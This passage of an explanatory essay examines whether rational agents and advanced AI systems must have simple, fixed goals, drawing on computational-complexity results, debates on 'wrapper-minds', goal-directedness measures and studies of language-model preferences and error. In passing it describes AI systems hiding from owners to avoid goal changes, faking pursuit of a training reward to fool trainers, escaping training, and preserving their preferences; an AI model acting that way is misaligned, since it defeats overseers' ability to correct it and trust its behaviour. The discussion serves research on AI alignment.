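where v increases with each of its inputs but need not be a sum. Segal's formula for the mother with one treat, a + b + ab, has this form. As her preference for a fair toss shows, it can violate independence, whereas Camara's agents always satisfy it.

On a product menu, the two kinds of bracketing lead to the same choices. Since v increases with each input, the agent does best by maximising each expected utility separately, just as it would if v were a sum. An experiment with only product menus therefore can't show whether someone who brackets satisfies the independence axiom. To test this, the experimenter would have to offer choices between whole packages, such as a fair toss together with a treat for Abbie. Ke and Zhang also show that larger brackets make it easier to avoid choices like losing $10 for nothing, because the agent considers more of its income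 together.

### Choosing "as if"

When critics object that maximising expected utility requires difficult calculations, economists often reply that people need only choose as if they were maximising it. Bossaerts, Yadav and Murawski (2018), in *Uncertainty and computational complexity*, call this a false defence. Someone whose choices always match the solutions to a hard problem has solved that problem somehow, and it is no easier to solve by intuition.

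Bossaerts and colleagues also argue that the completeness axiom is itself implausible. Ten goods already form 1,024 bundles, a typical American supermarket has over 40,000 products, and they think a shopper would need to compare all the available options in pairs. This argument is weaker, because the agent needs only a rule that can settle any comparison, not a list of all the answers. The 1,024 bundles form 523,776 pairs, but an agent can settle all of them by giving each of the ten goods a weight and adding up the weights in each bundle. Even an arbitrary ranking of the bundles can be worked out from about 9,000 well-chosen comparisons.

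Finding the best option can be hard even when comparing any two options is easy. Bossaerts and colleagues illustrate this with the knapsack problem, in which someone has to pack the most valuable set of items without exceeding a weight limit.

| Item | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 31 | 141 | 46 | 30 | 74 | 105 | 119 | 160 | 59 | 71 |
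| Weight | 21 | 97 | 32 | 21 | 52 | 75 | 86 | 116 | 43 | 54 |

The items are listed from highest to lowest value per unit of weight. A packer who takes them in that order gets A to E, with a value of 322 and a weight of 223, and nothing else fits. The best set leaves out A and consists of B, E and H, with a value of 375 and a weight of exactly 265.

In an experiment that Bossaerts and colleagues review, each problem of this kind had 10 to 12 items, and participants had five minutes to solve it. About 77 per cent found the best set when taking items in order of value per weight was enough, but only about 7 per cent found it in the hardest problems, although people spent more effort on those. Bossaerts (2026), in *Decision-Making when Computational Complexity Drives Uncertainty*, discusses evidence that people don't decide in advance how much effort a hard problem deserves, and that early brain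 signals don't reflect its difficulty. People seem to discover how hard a problem is by working on it.

The packer's goal is very simple, since it only adds up values, but the weight limit makes it hard to maximise. A simple goal therefore doesn't guarantee a tractable problem when some combinations are unavailable. On a product menu, where every combination is available, an agent can maximise even a very complicated utility function by taking the largest amount at each choice, provided nothing is uncertain and more of everything is better.

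### How much the theorems exclude

Camara's theorems describe how the computation required grows as menus get longer. They don't apply to a single menu, or to any fixed number of menus, because an algorithm can store the best answers in advance. A computer can try all 1,024 combinations of ten yes-or-no decisions in an instant, but it can't try every combination of a hundred, and a supermarket shopper faces more decisions than that. The definition of tractability is also broad enough to include a method whose running time grows as the hundredth power of the menu's length.

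All the theorems depend on unproved conjectures. P ≠ NP is a fairly safe assumption. In a 2018 poll, 88 per cent of the theoretical computer scientists who responded believed it. The conjectures behind the Hadwiger theorem and the trilemma are stronger, so they are more likely to be false. Camara's paper appeared at a conference on economics and computation in 2022, and Camara (2024) made the same main claims in a talk on *Computationally Tractable Choice*. In 2026, Camara's website listed the paper as a working paper under revision for the *Journal of Political Economy*.

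It would be hard to tell from an agent's purchases that its goal is intractable. Federico Echenique and colleagues showed in 2011 that if some utility function fits a finite record of a consumer's purchases, a tractable one fits it too. Camara gets a much stronger restriction by considering gambles and requiring the agent to choose correctly from every possible menu.

That requirement also invites the objection that the theorems concern only the worst cases. Bossaerts and colleagues write that the hardest instances of several famous problems lie in a narrow range, and that little is known about how often people meet them. They add, however, that many of the real cases researchers have studied are hard.

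Camara, in *Tractable Choice* (2023), replies with the example of an algorithm that takes a minute on 99 per cent of menus and a year on the rest. An agent can run the algorithm for a minute and, if it hasn't finished, settle for a worse option. This agent always chooses in time but isn't rational by the standard definition, which requires the best choice from every menu. Camara concludes that anyone who thinks the agent is reasonable should object to the definition of rationality rather than to the theorems.

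The reply is fair, but it also limits what the theorems imply about goals. The agent in the example can have a utility function with many interactions and still maximise it in 99 choices out of 100. It is not an exact maximiser, and an observer who looked only at the other 1 per cent of its choices might find no utility function that fits them. But to predict most of what the agent does, the observer would still need to know its complicated goal, because a simple additive one would give wrong predictions whenever the interactions mattered.

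## Whether advanced AI agents should be expected to have simple, fixed goals

The best-known picture of a dangerous AI is a machine that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. This picture makes four claims about the machine's goal: that it is short to describe, concerns a single quantity, never changes, and guides everything the machine does. People often argue for one of these claims and assume the others, but any one of them can be false while the other three are true.

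| Agent | Short to describe? | Single quantity? | Never changes? | Governs everything it does? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A machine that maximises the tax due under a code of several thousand pages | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The agent with the utility function p³k²m | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| A courier robot whose owner gives it a new goal each morning, such as delivering the most parcels on Monday and the most letters on Tuesday | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
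| A woman who has always wanted the largest possible stamp collection, but spends most of her time on her job and family | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The tax machine counts only money, but anyone who wants to write down its goal has to include the whole code.

The courier robot's goal changes overnight, which is different from having one fixed goal with a condition in it, "parcels on Monday, letters on Tuesday". The two kinds of robot behave differently when one day's work affects the next. A robot with the conditional goal would use a spare hour on Monday to sort Tuesday's letters. A robot whose goal changes would have no reason on Monday to do this. If it foresaw the change, it would rather hide from its owner overnight and go on delivering parcels.

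People may also expect simple goals because the program of an ideal maximiser is so short. It lists the possible plans, predicts what each might lead to, calculates their expected utilities and carries out the best one. But it calls the utility function in a single line, and that line is the same whether the function counts paperclips or looks up values in a table with a million entries. Conversely, a good chess program is long even though checkmate can be defined in one sentence.

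### The case against wrapper-minds

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist uses the name "wrapper-mind" for an agent with one fixed goal wrapped around all its abilities. Such an agent can learn anything and adopt any number of temporary aims, but nothing it learns can change its final goal. That goal can be of any length. One commenter noted that, on the standard view, human values could themselves be a wrapper-mind's goal, though a much more detailed one than making paperclips.

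Humans became far more capable than other apes without a fixed goal, so nostalgebraist questions why advanced AI should be expected to have one. People reason from ends to means in every part of life, but they apply this skill to whatever aims they have at the time, and they often welcome changes in those aims. A child who loves spaceships at eight may love engineering at eighteen and theoretical physics at thirty. A wrapper-mind, whose goal is fixed, could start with the eight-year-old's goal, learn all the physics, and still want only spaceships as the eight-year-old understood them.

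Another of nostalgebraist's examples is a parent who says she loves her child unconditionally, then hears of a machine that could replace the child's mind with Napoleon's and realises she wouldn't love the result. For nostalgebraist, this shows that values change along with beliefs. A commenter replies that her value hasn't changed, because it always had a condition, and that she now describes it more accurately. That seems right about the parent, who would probably have agreed if asked earlier. The reply doesn't work for the eight-year-old who loves spaceships, because that love contains no unstated condition about theoretical physics.

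The question matters to nostalgebraist because a powerful wrapper-mind with a slightly wrong goal would push the world to extremes that suit nobody else, and no argument could change that goal. An agent without this structure might be uncertain about its values and open to persuasion.

A common reason for expecting fixed goals is that agents protect the goals they have. If someone offered Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people, he would refuse it, because he doesn't want people to die. This explains how a fixed goal would last, but not how an agent would come to have one, which is nostalgebraist's question.

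A better answer starts with an agent whose goals change. A commenter compares it to Alice, who turns into a werewolf at every full moon. Alice has a reason to chain up the werewolf or find a cure, and the werewolf has a reason to stop her. Both might do better by agreeing on a permanent compromise than by undoing each other's work every month. An agent that foresees and dislikes a change in its goals therefore has a reason to settle on permanent ones. But the compromise could easily be more complicated than either original goal. The argument also doesn't apply to changes the agent welcomes, as most people welcome growing up.

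Building a wrapper-mind on purpose is also difficult in practice because somebody has to write down the goal. If a paperclip machine's utility depends on what its cameras show, it will keep them pointed at its paperclips, because turning them away counts as losing the paperclips. If its utility depends on its internal model of the world, the designers must know in advance how a much more advanced system will represent paperclips, and the function may stop making sense when the machine adopts new concepts. Developers can avoid these problems by training the system to estimate utility from examples, but then further examples can change the goal.

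### Does training select for a fixed goal?

Thane Ruthenis, another writer on AI safety, argues that training pushes AI systems towards being wrapper-minds, even if it never produces a pure one. Training changes a system in small steps that, on average, improve its score on some reward, R. In a narrow setting, the trained system needn't pursue R. A calculator works without having any goals, and a collection of habits, each suited to certain circumstances, can also score well.

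Suppose that training covers more situations than the system's memory could hold habits for. The system then has to invent new habits, so it needs an internal process that produces them. If this process aims at anything other than R, that aim will conflict with R in some situation and lower the score, and training will correct the process. In other situations the system will be short of resources, and any effort it spends on another goal could make it fail. Ruthenis concludes that training will tend to remove the other goals until only R remains. In one example, developers had trained a program to find cheese in mazes, but it had learned to pursue something that usually accompanied the cheese. Ruthenis expects that with enough variety in the mazes, it would have learned to seek the cheese itself.

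Commenters disputed several steps of this argument. A system that wanted something other than R, but understood how its trainers scored it, could score just as well by acting as if it wanted R, so the trainers couldn't tell from the scores which goal it had. Such a system might still be a wrapper-mind with a different goal. Training also stops correcting a system that avoids trying anything new or escapes from the training process, and a system can do either without pursuing R. Even if a perfect pursuer of R would need no more correction, training may not be able to produce one through small steps. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, but people don't plan their lives around that aim, probably because no small genetic change would have made them do so.

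The process that invents new habits needn't control the rest of the system either. A person in an unfamiliar city can work out how to get around, then go back to pursuing the same mixture of aims as before. Ruthenis replies that a collection of drives that served R in every situation would behave just like a wrapper-mind, which is true, but training never covers every situation. One critic complained that the argument is close to a tautology, because training counts as sufficiently varied only if it produces a pursuer of R.

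Ruthenis accepts that real training may stop halfway, as it did with humans, and that the final goal may only approximate R. The remaining claim is that training pushes a system towards R, and this pressure doesn't favour simple goals. If developers score a system on a thousand separate tests, R combines all of them, and a system that pursued R perfectly would have a goal as complex as the whole collection.

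### Rules and reasons

Many people's goals include rules, such as never telling a lie. Ngo remarked in an online discussion that people ordinarily find such goals simple, but that they are very complicated to describe in terms of utility. He thinks this is a reason not to rely mainly on utility theory when thinking about the goals of future AI systems.

For example, suppose a woman can tell at most one lie a day, and each lie lowers her utility by 1. She will lie today if that saves her from lying on two later days, but the rule forbids lying to avoid other lies. To prevent this, a lie could lower her utility by 1 on the first day, ½ on the second, ¼ on the third and so on. Over any finite number of days, all the later lies together would then lower her utility by less than one lie now, so she would never lie to avoid other lies. But nobody who follows the rule thinks a lie on Friday is half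 as bad as a lie on Thursday.

If outcomes can include the whole history, "very complicated" is too strong for this rule, because the weights take only one line to write. Shah's construction does the same for any other rule. Ngo's point is more convincing if it means that the utility function adds nothing to the rule.

Ngo's opponent in the discussion agreed that simple rules often describe people best, but defended utility functions for other cases. Someone who expects agents to have simple goals and simple beliefs will make different predictions from someone who expects them to follow simple rules. For example, if a commuter's train doesn't run, we can't predict what she will do next from the rule "take the 8.15", but we can guess from her goal of getting to work that she will look for a bus. On this view, the claim that simple utility functions explain the behaviour of highly capable agents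 is empirical. Ngo's opponent was unsure what argument would support that claim, and didn't think the usual coherence arguments did.

The claim is also hard to check by watching what an agent does. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that a shopper's purchases always fit a contrived utility function like Shah's as well as a reasonable one. Looking for the simplest explanation doesn't fully solve the problem. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that a preference for simplicity can't distinguish someone who maximises u from someone who perversely minimises −u, because both make the same choices and the two descriptions are about equally short.

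Zhi-Xuan's group suggests assuming instead that people make sensible use of limited time and brainpower. This assumption counts against the perverse minimiser and any utility function too hard for a person to maximise, such as those in Camara's theorems.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that preferences are not basic, because people construct them from reasons and values. For instance, to judge whether an action is helpful, someone has to work out what the other person is trying to do and whether the action brings them closer to doing it. The phrase "be helpful" is short, but a program that could apply it would be very long. So whether a goal counts as short depends on which concepts the agent already has. A language model that has learned to use the word "helpful" might store the goal in very little space, while the same goal would take up most of a simpler machine's memory.

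### Measuring whether a system has a goal

Any system fits some utility function, but description length can distinguish a system that has a goal from one that people can merely describe as having one. The test compares the length of the best-fitting utility function with the length of the policy. For example, three robots move in a maze of 100 squares and can try to move in four directions from each square, so a full list of directions takes 2 bits per square.

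| Robot | Policy | Utility function | Bits saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the shortest route to its charger | 200 bits | 7 bits, to name the charger's square | 193 |
| Follows a list of directions that somebody drew at random | 200 bits | 200 bits, to reward each direction on the list | 0 |
| Always tries to go north | 2 bits | 2 bits, to reward going north | 0 |

Only the first robot has a goal that is much shorter than its policy.

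These figures leave out the planner, the program that finds the shortest route to a given square. If the policy's description may use a planner too, it can be "run the planner for this square", which also takes only 7 bits. The comparison is therefore informative only if the policy's description can't contain a planner, or if long calculations count against a description. If the planner itself takes 2,000 bits, it isn't worth including for one maze. But if the robot finds a charger on the same square in 1,000 different mazes, the lists of directions take 200,000 bits, while the planner and the goal together take 2,007.

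By this test, a system can clearly have a goal even if that goal is very complicated. If the robot's goal had a hundred exceptions that each took 20 bits to describe, the planner and the goal would together take 4,007 bits, which is still only about a fiftieth of the length of the lists.

A related measure comes from Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, and uses probabilities instead of lengths. Their measure compares two ways of producing a policy. One draws a policy at random from all possible policies, while the other draws a reward function at random and then finds a policy that is nearly optimal for it. The policy's goal-directedness is

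G = P(policy | drawn through a reward) / P(policy | drawn directly).

This roughly compares description lengths, because the most efficient code for something with probability p uses about log₂(1/p) bits. A policy with G = 8 takes about 3 fewer bits to describe through a reward than directly.

The probabilities are hard to calculate, so Xu and Rivera trained a classifier to guess whether each policy came from a reward or was random. If the two origins are equally common and the classifier gives a probability of 0.9 that a policy came from a reward, G is 0.9/0.1 = 9. They tested this on 10,000 small artificial worlds, each with ten states and four actions, in which the agent could always stay in its current state. Half the policies were optimal for some reward and half were random. The most useful clue was whether a policy stayed in the same state, followed by how many other states it could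 reach. Policies that moved about and could reach more states scored as more goal-directed. Combining the clues raised accuracy by only about 1 to 4 percentage points, and a small neural network did no better than a simple statistical formula.

A high G doesn't imply a simple goal, because a random reward function has no pattern. A variant of the measure comes closer to measuring simplicity by using rewards that are near zero almost everywhere, which force the agent to look further ahead.

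Xu and Rivera tried to extend this variant to the language model LLaMA-2-7B. They further trained copies of the model on mathematics problems, basing the training signal on every token (a word or part of a word), on ten random tokens per text, or on just one. A classifier given only the models' internal activity learned to tell these copies apart. It still ranked them in the right order after further training on a different set of problems, with the one-token models first and the every-token models last. The style of training therefore leaves a trace, but this is weak evidence about goals, because predicting one token per text doesn't require a model to look ahead in the way that a distant reward does.

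### Do language models' preferences fit a utility function?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500. The outcomes ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth, and the models had to reply with "A" or "B". Mazeika's group asked the questions in both orders, pooled the answers, and fitted a random-utility model in which each outcome's utility varies round an average μ with a spread σ. The probability of choosing x over y is then

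Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If the averages differ by 1 and both spreads are 0.5, for example, the model chooses the better outcome about 92 per cent of the time.

This formula predicted a language model's choices better the more capable the model was. In the largest models, preferences were circular in fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples of outcomes, compared with 25 per cent for random answers. That is a strong result, but 500 outcomes make 20,708,500 triples, so a rate of 1 per cent would still mean about 207,000 circular triples.

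Mazeika and colleagues also found that more capable models came closer to expected utility, meaning that the utility they assigned to a lottery, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, was closer to the average utility of its prizes. This also held when the models had to judge the probabilities themselves, such as the chance of a Democrat winning the American presidency in 2028. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named their highest-utility option just over 60 per cent of the time.

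None of this suggests that the models' goals are simple. The formula has two adjustable numbers for each outcome, 1,000 in all, so it could fit any ranking. An arbitrary ranking of 500 outcomes takes about 3,767 bits to write down, and the study didn't test whether the models' rankings could be described in fewer. Where it did look for a pattern, it found that the utility GPT-4o assigned to different amounts of a good closely followed a logarithm, which is nonlinear.

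The study provides even less evidence about determinism, because it pools the answers to each question. Suppose a model always replies "A", whatever the options are. Pooling its answers across both orders of the options makes it appear indifferent, because it chooses each outcome half the time, even though its replies are perfectly predictable. Pooling sensibly prevents such habits from distorting the ranking, but it also hides how much a single answer depends on the wording or on chance.

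The evidence on whether the goals are fixed is mixed. Mazeika's group had models rate descriptions of futures in which their preference between two outcomes had reversed. Larger models gave lower utilities to the futures that reversed their stronger preferences, as Gandhi would. But the models were only rating descriptions, and the study found no sign that they actively resist such changes. Further training also easily changed a small model's preferences, raising its agreement with the majority of a simulated citizens' assembly from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent of test questions.

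GPT-4o's choices between money now and money later also raise doubts about whether such agents' plans would be stable. The choices fit a hyperbolic curve, in which an extra month's delay matters less the further away it is. Suppose an agent divides every sum by 1 plus the number of months it must wait. It prefers $100 now to $150 in a month, which is worth only $75 to it. But it prefers $150 in thirteen months to $100 in twelve, because these are worth about $10.70 and $7.70 to it. If it applies the same curve each month, it will plan to wait for the $150, then change its mind when the $100 becomes available.

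### How much of a model's error is random?

Whatever goals an AI system has, it may fail to pursue them consistently. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, split models' errors into a systematic part, called bias, and a random part, called variance. For squared errors,

error = bias² + variance,

and the share of the error that comes from variance is the "error-incoherence". Suppose three faulty thermostats should keep a room at 20 degrees. Where the table gives two settings, the thermostat picks either with equal probability.

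| Setting | Average | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 23 | 23 | 9 | 0 | 0% |
| 17 or 23 | 20 | 0 | 9 | 100% |
| 20 or 26 | 23 | 9 | 9 | 50% |

The first thermostat behaves as if it had the wrong goal, and the second as if it had the right goal but pursued it badly.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the random share of their errors became. This partly reflects difficulty, since harder questions take longer, but when the attempts at the same question were compared, the longer half still had a higher random share than the shorter half, with similar accuracy.

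Model size had mixed effects. As Qwen3 models grew, their errors on easy questions became more systematic, while on the hardest questions the random share of their errors stayed the same or rose, though that trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, small networks learned to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. As these networks grew, their bias fell much faster than their variance, so they learned which point to aim for sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

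Hägele's group concludes that when advanced AI systems fail at complex tasks, they will probably fail inconsistently rather than by steadily pursuing a wrong goal. The measurements support this only in part. The random share of a model's error can rise without the model becoming more erratic. If bias² falls from 8 to 1 and variance from 2 to 1, the random share rises from 20 to 50 per cent, even though both kinds of error have shrunk. The tasks also had clear right answers, and the group warns that bias could dominate if developers train a system towards the wrong objective.

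Variance also doesn't show that an agent lacks a goal. Suppose a saboteur takes a test with four options per question and always picks one of the three wrong answers at random. If 1 stands for the chosen option and 0 for the others, her squared error is 2 on every question, of which 4/3 is bias² and 2/3 is variance. A third of her error therefore counts as incoherent, though she pursues her goal perfectly. A student who names the same wrong capital city every time has no variance, but he does so because he has a false belief rather than an unusual goal.

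Some of the randomness also comes from how people run the models. A language model normally draws each token at random from a softmax distribution. For the science and general knowledge questions, Hägele's group also varied the worked examples before each question. An operator who always took the most probable token and kept the examples the same would remove most of this variance without changing what the model had learned.

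Averaging a model's answers also reduces variance. When Hägele's group averaged up to 32 of o4-mini's answers to the same science question, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. Mazeika's group also pooled repeated answers before looking for a utility function, which helps explain why it found larger models more coherent while Hägele's group found them sometimes less so. A model can have a stable ranking on average and still give unreliable individual answers. An AI agent in the real world often gets only one attempt, because it can't undo an action to try again and average the results.
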